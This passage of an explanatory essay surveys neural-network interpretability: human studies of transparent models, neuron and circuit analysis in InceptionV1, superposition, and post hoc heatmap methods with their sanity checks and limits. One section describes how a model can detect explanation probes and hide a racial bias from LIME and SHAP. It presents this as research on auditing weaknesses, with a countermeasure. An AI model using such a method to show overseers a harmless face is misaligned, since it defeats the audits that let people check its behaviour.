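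Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan moves too quickly from the goals to the conclusion. They suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself or may be an all-purpose means, as money is in daily life. The second reply is stronger, because people can want a system to be safe without being able to list every way it could fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this kind of incompleteness as the main reason for wanting interpretability. Lipton mentions a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because such patients had received more aggressive treatment, but using the model to decide who needs care would have endangered them. Anyone who can read the model's weights may notice that asthma lowers the predicted risk and ask why, while a tester would have had to think of asthma first.

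The online essay *EIS II* shares Krishnan's objection to narrow definitions and uses a broad one instead. It counts any insight that helps someone learn or do what they want with a model, even the fact that the model handles 85 percent of the data correctly. That may suit researchers, but almost any finding would meet this definition, so requiring interpretability in this sense would not help a hospital choose a system.

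Krishnan's argument is therefore a good one against a rule that only requires the model to be interpretable, but much weaker against a rule that specifies a person, a task and a test.

### Do people make better use of a simple, visible model?

Experiments are needed to find out whether a model that passes such a test helps anyone. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record beforehand.

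Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, in all but one case, the same prediction. Only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. An extra group estimated prices without a model.

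Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the researchers included some that the model badly mispriced. It added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did people follow the visible two-input model more than the hidden eight-input one? | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom error? |
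|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | No | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates first | No | No |
| 4 | 800 | Warning about odd apartments | Not tested | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The visible two-input model was easier to simulate, in that people who saw it were clearly better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the hidden eight-input model did (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but they departed from its predictions just as much.

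The third experiment used another measure, weight of advice, which is how far a person moves their estimate towards the model's prediction, divided by the initial gap between the two. Someone who first estimates 800,000 dollars, sees a prediction of 1.2 million and settles on 1 million scores 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two models either.

The harm from visible weights is the more surprising result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute it to information overload: people busy reading the weights overlook the strange floor plan. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, because the disadvantage essentially disappeared once a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A later analysis of the first two experiments also fits, though it is weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned the comparison. The visible eight-input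 model, which put the most numbers on the screen, gave the worst results for guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices.

The participants were laypeople pricing apartments with a linear model, and doctors reading X-rays might behave differently. The two-input model may also have looked too crude to trust, because participants could see six facts it ignored. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that people will use a model well if they can understand it.

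Despite these results, visible weights can still be useful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their trap after seeing in the weights how much a bathroom added to the model's predicted price, and they say that such debugging would have been harder with a black box. The hospital's engineer, who has time to look for weaknesses, is in a similar position to the researchers. The doctor on duty is more like the study's participants, and might benefit more from a warning that an X-ray is unusual, or from having to write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's output of 0.82.

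## Whether single neurons have readable meanings

A CNN would be easier to understand if each of its neurons stood for something a person could name. The whole network would still be too large to work through by hand, but it would be decomposable, meaning that its parts would make sense. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on InceptionV1, a CNN that Google built in 2014 to classify ImageNet's everyday photographs. After thousands of hours of study, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded in *Zoom In* (2020) that its neurons are usually understandable. They also described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which became the standard evidence that neurons are harder to understand than this conclusion suggests. In October 2026, Cammarata announced that he and his colleagues had misread that neuron.

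### How researchers read a neuron

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that give the neuron a high output. If they all contain a curve that bends the same way, the neuron may be a curve detector. The strongest examples can mislead, because the neuron may also respond a little less strongly to something quite different. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, therefore picked photographs at random from ten levels of output between zero and the maximum.

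A photograph contains many things, any of which might have made the neuron fire. Feature visualization avoids this problem by generating an image for the neuron, so that whatever appears in it is there because it made the neuron fire more. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. It starts from random noise and repeatedly shifts each pixel x in the direction that raises the neuron's output a: x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x.

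Researchers can also look at a neuron's weights. The incoming weights show which earlier neurons raise or lower its output, and the outgoing weights show which later neurons depend on it.

Olah and colleagues applied all of these methods to a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. When the researchers showed the neurons artificial curves, each fired only for curves near its own orientation, and the neurons responded weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. As the researchers gradually rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron's output faded and its neighbour's grew. They also set a group of weights by hand, following their theory of how the neurons work, and the result behaved much like the original. They concede that a curve detector might still respond to something else on rare occasions.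 But the evidence is about as strong as any available for a single neuron, and *Curve Detectors* reports such neurons in every vision model the researchers explored in detail.

### From neurons to circuits

A circuit is a group of neurons together with the weights that connect them. The curve detectors belong to a circuit that spans two layers. Each one receives input from simpler curve detectors in the layer below, through a 5×5 grid of weights for each pair. If the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along an arc, with zeros and small negative numbers around them. The later neuron thus adds up evidence for small pieces of curve at every point along a larger one. If the simpler neuron prefers the opposite orientation, its weights along the arc are negative and count against the curve. These are ordinary weights, and they can be interpreted only once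 someone knows what the neurons at both ends respond to.

Another circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads and spans four layers. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, so a network trained on it needs many neurons for them. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, each with negative weights onto the other. Later neurons respond to both. In a much simplified version, let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

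left = ReLU(l − r), right = ReLU(r − l), head = left + right.

With l = 5 and r = 1, the pathways give 4 and 0, so "head" is 4. The mirror image gives 0 and 4, so "head" is also 4. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts with l = 5 and r = 5 gives a "head" of 0. The real circuit is less strict because some connections bypass the two pathways. The finding still surprised the researchers because a network could have detected dogs by counting eyes and snouts, regardless of their arrangement.

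Researchers can also test whether an account of a circuit is wrong by editing the circuit's weights, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the result.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55, in a later layer, fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produced whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues said that no subtle shared feature connected them. They called such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

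Polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

Olah and colleagues proposed superposition to explain why such neurons form. This is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. They based it on another circuit in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars by their windows above and their wheels below. In the next layer they found no such neuron, and the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs.

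A small example shows how sharing could work. Two neurons, A and B, store three features:

| In the image | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover all three:

cat = ReLU(A − B), car = ReLU(B − A), dog = ReLU(A + B − 1).

For a dog these formulas give 0, 0 and 1, and they also work for a cat or a car alone. But if a cat sits on a car, the signals add up to A = 1 and B = 1, and the next layer detects only a dog. Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Neuron A also fires for both cats and dogs, so a person studying it could not tell them apart without looking at B. Confusion is less of a problem in a layer with hundreds of neurons, which has room for an enormous number of patterns that barely overlap.

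Researchers have built tiny networks to study superposition. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one from the AI company Anthropic that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. Superposition may not explain the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, however, because mixed neurons can also arise without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network with no more features than neurons could still represent each feature by a blend of several neurons.

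### Unmixing neurons with a second network

If superposition is the trouble, researchers need to find the features behind the shared neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite the first one's neuron outputs as a sum of a few patterns. Let x be the list of all neuron outputs in a layer at one position in the image. The autoencoder approximates it as

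x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of neuron outputs (called a direction), and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that pattern in x. Training penalises errors in the approximation. It also adds a penalty for strong features, in Gorton's version the sum of each strength times the length of its direction, multiplied by a constant λ.

In the example, the outputs A = 1 and B = 1 could come from a dog or from a cat on a car. The penalty is about 1.41 for the dog, whose direction has length √2, and 2 for the cat on a car, which uses two features of length 1. The penalty therefore favours the dog, which is usually the right reading if cats seldom sit on cars.

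Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. The known curve-detecting neurons did not cover every orientation. The autoencoders found features for several of the missing orientations, and tests with artificial curves confirmed that these features responded as expected. The network was already detecting those curves with combinations of neurons that researchers had not examined.

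Gorton also looked at a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each curve, but kept a third feature that still responded to both. With a larger λ, the double feature shrank and the single ones grew. This fits Gorton's suspicion that the double feature was a failure of the method. It also means that the number of meanings in a neuron depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

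Gorton presents these findings as early examples, not a systematic survey. Later experiments showed that many features span parts of a layer that the main study had analysed separately, so the study must have missed some. Researchers have also extracted readable features from language models whose weights were still random, so a readable feature does not prove that the network learned anything. Sparse autoencoders have nonetheless become a standard tool, and some designers now use autoencoder features as the named concepts from which a classifier must compute its answer.

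### Whether the readable neurons matter

A neuron with a clear meaning can still contribute little to the network's answers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested this by deleting neurons from trained image networks and measuring how far accuracy fell. Neurons that fired mainly for one class, and so were easy to name, were no more important than neurons with no clear preference. Networks that did well on new images also withstood deletions better than networks that had memorised their training images. A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a neuron is unused, since others may carry the same information. But an engineer who listed only the neurons with obvious meanings could miss much of what the network relies on.

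Another result against using single neurons to explain a network comes from AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared its neurons with principal components, the combinations of neurons that capture most of the variation in their outputs. The principal components accounted for more of what the network does and were easier for people to interpret.

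Activation atlases likewise show what neurons do together. Shan Carter and colleagues introduced them in 2019 in *Activation Atlas*. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the outputs of a whole layer at one position in each. They arranged the recordings on a map, with similar ones close together, and used feature visualization to draw a picture for each area. The map showed which patterns raised the score for "wok" and which raised the score for "frying pan". Noodles raised the score for "wok", and by pasting them into the corner of a photograph of a frying pan, the researchers could fool the network into calling it a wok.

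The noodles are a shortcut, since they often appear with woks but do not make a pan a wok. The researchers saw the noodles on the map first and designed the test afterwards. This order is useful because, without such a map, the engineer at the imagined hospital would have to guess that portable X-ray machines might be a problem before testing for them. An atlas of the hospital's network might show a patch that looks like a portable machine, though the engineer would still have to recognise it.

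### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. By this account, neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay on October 30 clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

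This directly contradicts what Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020. A V shape is also a better description than "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect a response to pool tables, though it is less obvious how a V shape would account for the cat legs.

Cammarata has found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose, such as facing a certain way, whether the object is a dog or a car. These neurons would look polysemantic to anyone who describes neurons only by object names. Cammarata also rejects the circuit that gave superposition its name as an example of it. If the network had stored a car signal in dog neurons, some later neuron should have recovered it, as the formulas in the small example do. Cammarata says that no later neuron does, and knows of no other published circuit in which one does.

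Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out during training from one thing to related things. Each step is small, but the first and last things it detects can look unrelated. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The most important evidence for CNNs comes from a retraining experiment. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were readable. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the size and training data the same. By Cammarata's count, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer of the new version are easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one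 has separate neurons for different kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, one would expect the small networks to mix unrelated things instead. If the result holds for medical images, a company could make its CNN more readable by choosing a better architecture, without giving up capacity.

### The same claim for language models

Cammarata makes similar claims about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, each neuron has two "poles", one for its positive outputs and one for its negative outputs. About 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and Cammarata's team does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far into the weak outputs one looks.

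In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. These two figures are more comparable than the 1.7 percent and the 90 percent, which come from different models. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the increase. But the tools improved and the standard changed between the two counts, and the figures do not show how much each contributed.

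Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behavior on one grammar task. These results weaken the case for training a sparse autoencoder before studying a model.

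Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally relate to that fact.

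These studies cannot settle the question for CNNs, because CNNs have different kinds of layers and work on pixels instead of words. But they make it harder to assume that mixed neurons are a general feature of neural networks.

### How loose may a meaning be?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines "a single meaning" too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. He calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK.

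The worry about looseness is serious, because a clever person can find something in common between almost any two things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone notices that they all come from Italy. That might be a real discovery or just a label stretched to fit unrelated things. To find out, a researcher could test the neuron on other Italian things and on sports cars from Japan. If the description predicts the new responses, it is worth keeping, even if it sounds odd.

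Goodfire has run tests of this kind on another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to a separate model, which judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage and was right 95 percent of the time. However, the comparison passages were random text, and it is easier to tell a passage about boats from a random one than from a passage about harbours. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off and replaced their outputs with ones simulated from the descriptions. This undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. Most neurons had only one role or one dominant role, but Tigges and colleagues agree that some are polysemantic.

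They also found that the descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly. Weak outputs seem to matter less, since removing the weakest 92.2 percent raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. But that figure is an average over a lot of text, so a rare but dangerous error might barely change it.

### From the parts to the whole

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without ever being sure that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects, which sounds harmless, might combine with a neuron for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world.

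An engineer can interpret the neuron from the earlier example, which computes ReLU(3a − 2b), only by knowing what a and b respond to. Suppose a responds to cloudy lungs and b to an enlarged heart. The formula then expresses a sensible rule: cloudy lungs suggest pneumonia, but less so if the heart is enlarged, since heart failure may be the cause. If the formula subtracted only 0.1b instead of 2b, the engineer would have found a likely reason for the hospital's mistake.

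But that is one neuron with two inputs. A network with 10,000 neurons has nearly 50 million pairs of them, many answers depend on larger combinations, and these interactions remain even when the neurons have been named. Cammarata replies that understanding builds on itself, as in a crossword, because each deciphered neuron limits what its neighbours can mean. The dog-head circuit is a modest precedent, but nobody has yet explained everything a large network computes in this way.

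According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding networks by breaking them down into readable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

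## Explainability: giving reasons for one decision

The imagined hospital can give the patient a reason for the pneumonia score of 0.82 by running a separate method on the trained network and showing them the result, called a post hoc explanation. For images, this is usually a heatmap (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which scores each part of the image by its supposed contribution to the output.

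Suppose the heatmap is brightest over the cloudy part of the lungs. The doctor would probably accept it, because a doctor would look there too. That makes the explanation plausible. It is faithful only if those pixels raised the score, and the doctor cannot tell that from the heatmap. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how people see a highlighted object, conclude that the network uses it, and count this in the method's favour, even though the network may rely on something else. Conversely, a heatmap that lights up the edge of the X-ray makes the method look broken, but it may accurately show a shortcut the network has learned.

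### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is a popular heatmap method that works on almost any CNN without retraining. It starts from the last convolutional layer, because the channels there respond to complex patterns but still record roughly where those patterns are.

Let A(i, j, k) be the output of channel k at position (i, j), and let y be the pneumonia score before softmax. Backpropagation gives the gradient ∂y/∂A(i, j, k), which is how fast y would change if that one number rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over its Z positions to get a single weight for the channel, then adds up the weighted channels and applies ReLU:

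α(k) = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A(i, j, k), summed over all positions (i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ α(k) · A(i, j, k) ), summed over all channels k

Here is a tiny layer with two channels of 2×2 numbers:

```
Channel 1      Channel 2
4   0          0   5
2   1          1   3
```

Suppose that the gradients of the pneumonia score are these:

```
Channel 1      Channel 2
0.5   0.3      -0.2   -0.6
0.7   0.5      -0.4   -0.4
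```

They average 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.4 for channel 2. The top left of the map is then 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 0 = 2, and the top right is 0.5 × 0 − 0.4 × 5 = −2. The bottom row works out at 0.6 and −0.7. ReLU removes the negative numbers:

```
2.0   0
0.6   0
```

If channel 1 responds to cloudy lungs and channel 2 to an enlarged heart, the heatmap shows the clouding and leaves out the heart, even though the enlarged heart lowered the pneumonia score. Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU to keep only the evidence for a class, and because maps made without it sometimes highlight other things. But a doctor who suspects heart failure would want to see what ReLU removed. A second map, made for the "no pneumonia" score, might show it.

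The map is also coarse. In VGG, its 14×14 cells are stretched over the 224×224 image, so each cell covers 16×16 pixels. That is fine enough to locate part of a lung but not a thin line within it.

### Integrated gradients and a disagreement

A finer heatmap would score every pixel separately. The simplest way is to take the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, but this can miss pixels that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input:

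f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which makes x look irrelevant, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

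IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x(i) dt

As x goes from 0 to 2 in the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, and gives x a score of 1, while the plain gradient gives it a score of 0. Both are correct, but they measure different things. The plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to x, and integrated gradients divides up the difference between the output and the baseline's output. A patient who asks "why?" could be asking for either.

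Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), where x is the input and x′ is the baseline. Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the credit differently. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller number. The Shapley value, a concept from economics that underlies the popular method SHAP, gives each input half. It switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

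The scores also depend on the baseline. The formula multiplies by x(i) − x′(i), so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero, even if it affects the network's output. This is awkward for X-rays, where air in the lungs looks dark.

### LIME and counterfactuals

Both methods so far need access to the network's gradients. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs only the outputs. For an X-ray, it would hide different patches of the image, run each altered copy through the network, and fit a simple weighted sum g that predicts the network's scores from which patches are visible. The fit minimises

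Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g),

where π gives more weight to copies x′ that resemble the original and Ω penalises a complicated g. The patches with large weights are the explanation. Because LIME draws the altered copies at random, a second run can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that people should not overlook this and other sources of uncertainty.

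A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result, for example "if the base of the left lung had been clear, the score would have been below 0.5". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with European data protection law in mind, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. This works well for a loan application with ten entries. With images, the smallest change that flips the result is likely to produce an adversarial example, and the patient could not see the difference. Useful counterfactuals therefore have to be restricted to changes that make medical sense, which someone has to define.

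### Scrambling the network

It is hard to check any of these methods because nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that does not require knowing it. If a heatmap explains a network, replacing the network's learned weights with random ones should change the heatmap. They tried this on Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and redrew the heatmaps at each stage.

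The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but the Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, and it produces crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost at once.

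In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they matched more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, which is possible only by memorising. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, makes similar pictures, so someone judging by eye could take either for a good explanation.

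Later work has made the test look less decisive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a digit contains nothing except the digit, so even an untrained network may give a map that highlights it. They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for an untrained one, so it passed the test on this task, as did the plain gradient.

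Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. First, a method that outputs pure noise does extremely well on the test, because each map is unrelated to the last. Second, scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The lower layers still determine which parts of an image get through, and in a ResNet the signal can also bypass a scrambled block. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same.

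In a different kind of test, Binder and colleagues blurred image regions in the order of their heatmap scores and watched how the network's output changed. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking in the scrambling test. But as Sundararajan and colleagues had warned, the output may change simply because the network has never seen an image with pieces missing or altered.

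Everyone in this dispute accepts that a heatmap cannot explain a network it does not depend on. They disagree about whether scrambling is a good test of that dependence. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer and found that the maps did change. Passing is a reason not to reject a method yet, but it is weak evidence that the method's maps are right. There are other reasons for caution with chest X-rays. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites findings that heatmaps locate abnormalities less accurately than radiologists do, and that several methods fail tests of robustness and repeatability.

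### A limit on what attributions can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that no method in a large family can pass every test. For example, the functions below each take one input, x. All of them are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2, so completeness requires the attribution of x to be 1 for each.

| Function | Attribution at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
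|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | Output rises |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | No change |
| x − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) | 1 | Output falls |

Somebody who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether more of x would raise the output, lower it or leave it alone.

The theorem extends this to many inputs, under three conditions:

- The method is complete and also linear. Linear here means that if a model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify.
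- The baseline includes points outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A black image is normally far enough from any real photograph.
- The possible models include ones that behave in a given way near the input and bend freely elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Then, for any two ways the model might behave near the input, no procedure that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to tell them apart better than random guessing. This includes telling whether the model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

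The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still be informative for all the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. For CNNs on images, integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, and so did the plain gradient and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. However, these experiments treated single pixels as features, and doctors care about regions. The theorem also does not cover Grad-CAM, which is not complete, or linear models, for which attributions generally work. The plain gradient is guaranteed to detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change.

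Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. An engineer who suspects that the network reacts to the mark of a portable X-ray machine could test this without a heatmap by painting out the mark on a few hundred images and checking whether the scores change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because two equally accurate networks may rely on different features from a collinear pair. If clouded lungs and the mark of a portable machine usually appeared together in the training data, one version of the company's network might rely mainly on the clouding and the next on the mark. A ranking that stayed the same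 after the update would then be unfaithful to at least one version.

### Hiding a bias from the explanation

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a seller could also make explanations go wrong deliberately. LIME and SHAP probe a model with altered inputs, which often look quite unlike real data. A model that can detect these inputs can behave well on them and badly on real data, so the explanations hide the bad behaviour.

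The researchers used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and built a classifier that rated defendants as high-risk purely on whether they were African-American. They then added a detector for altered inputs:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where f is the racist classifier and ψ uses a harmless made-up feature. On every test record, LIME now ranked the harmless feature first instead of race. In one example the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight on the harmless feature went from 0 to 0.42. Yet on real records the altered classifier made the same predictions as the original in 100 percent of cases. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack removed race from the top place in 84 percent of cases, and the predictions matched the original in 91 percent.

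These were tables of data, not images, but Slack and colleagues cite work by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and others in which changes too small to see could alter an image's heatmap at will. *SHLIME* (2025) explores ways to counter the attacks on LIME and SHAP. An inspector can also still discover the bias by comparing the classifier's decisions for different groups of real people, because the attack leaves its behaviour on real records as biased as before.

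### Whether heatmaps help people

A heatmap that isn't perfectly faithful may still be useful, and experiments with people can show whether it is. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for 19 small studies. In one study, participants saw a photograph of a bird, a network's prediction and a Grad-CAM heatmap, and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones.

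In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same bird, each with its heatmap but without the species name, and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2 percent of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4 percent when it was wrong, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The heatmaps were therefore almost useless for correcting the network. There was no comparison group without heatmaps, because with the names hidden its members would have had no basis for choosing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, where opinions differ greatly, but this criticism hardly applies to a task with one right answer out of four.

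In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople whether a ResNet's label for an image was correct. A comparison group saw only the label and the network's confidence, while most participants also saw one kind of explanation. A third of the images were adversarial. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
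|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation, another heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the most striking object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did best with the similar photographs, and their performance did not differ significantly among the heatmaps. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either the photographs or extremal perturbation than with no explanation.

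Heatmaps look more helpful if one leaves out the adversarial images and weights the rest by how often they occur. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8 percent, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8 percent. But the heatmap made without the classifier produced a similar gain. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, so it may have helped just by drawing people's attention to the object.

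Neither experiment measured whether people came to understand the network. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 participants. People studied examples of a network's predictions with heatmaps, and then had to predict what the network would answer on new images, without heatmaps. There were three tasks. A network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. The last was ResNet-50, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the percentages of correct predictions in the final round:

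| Training with | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
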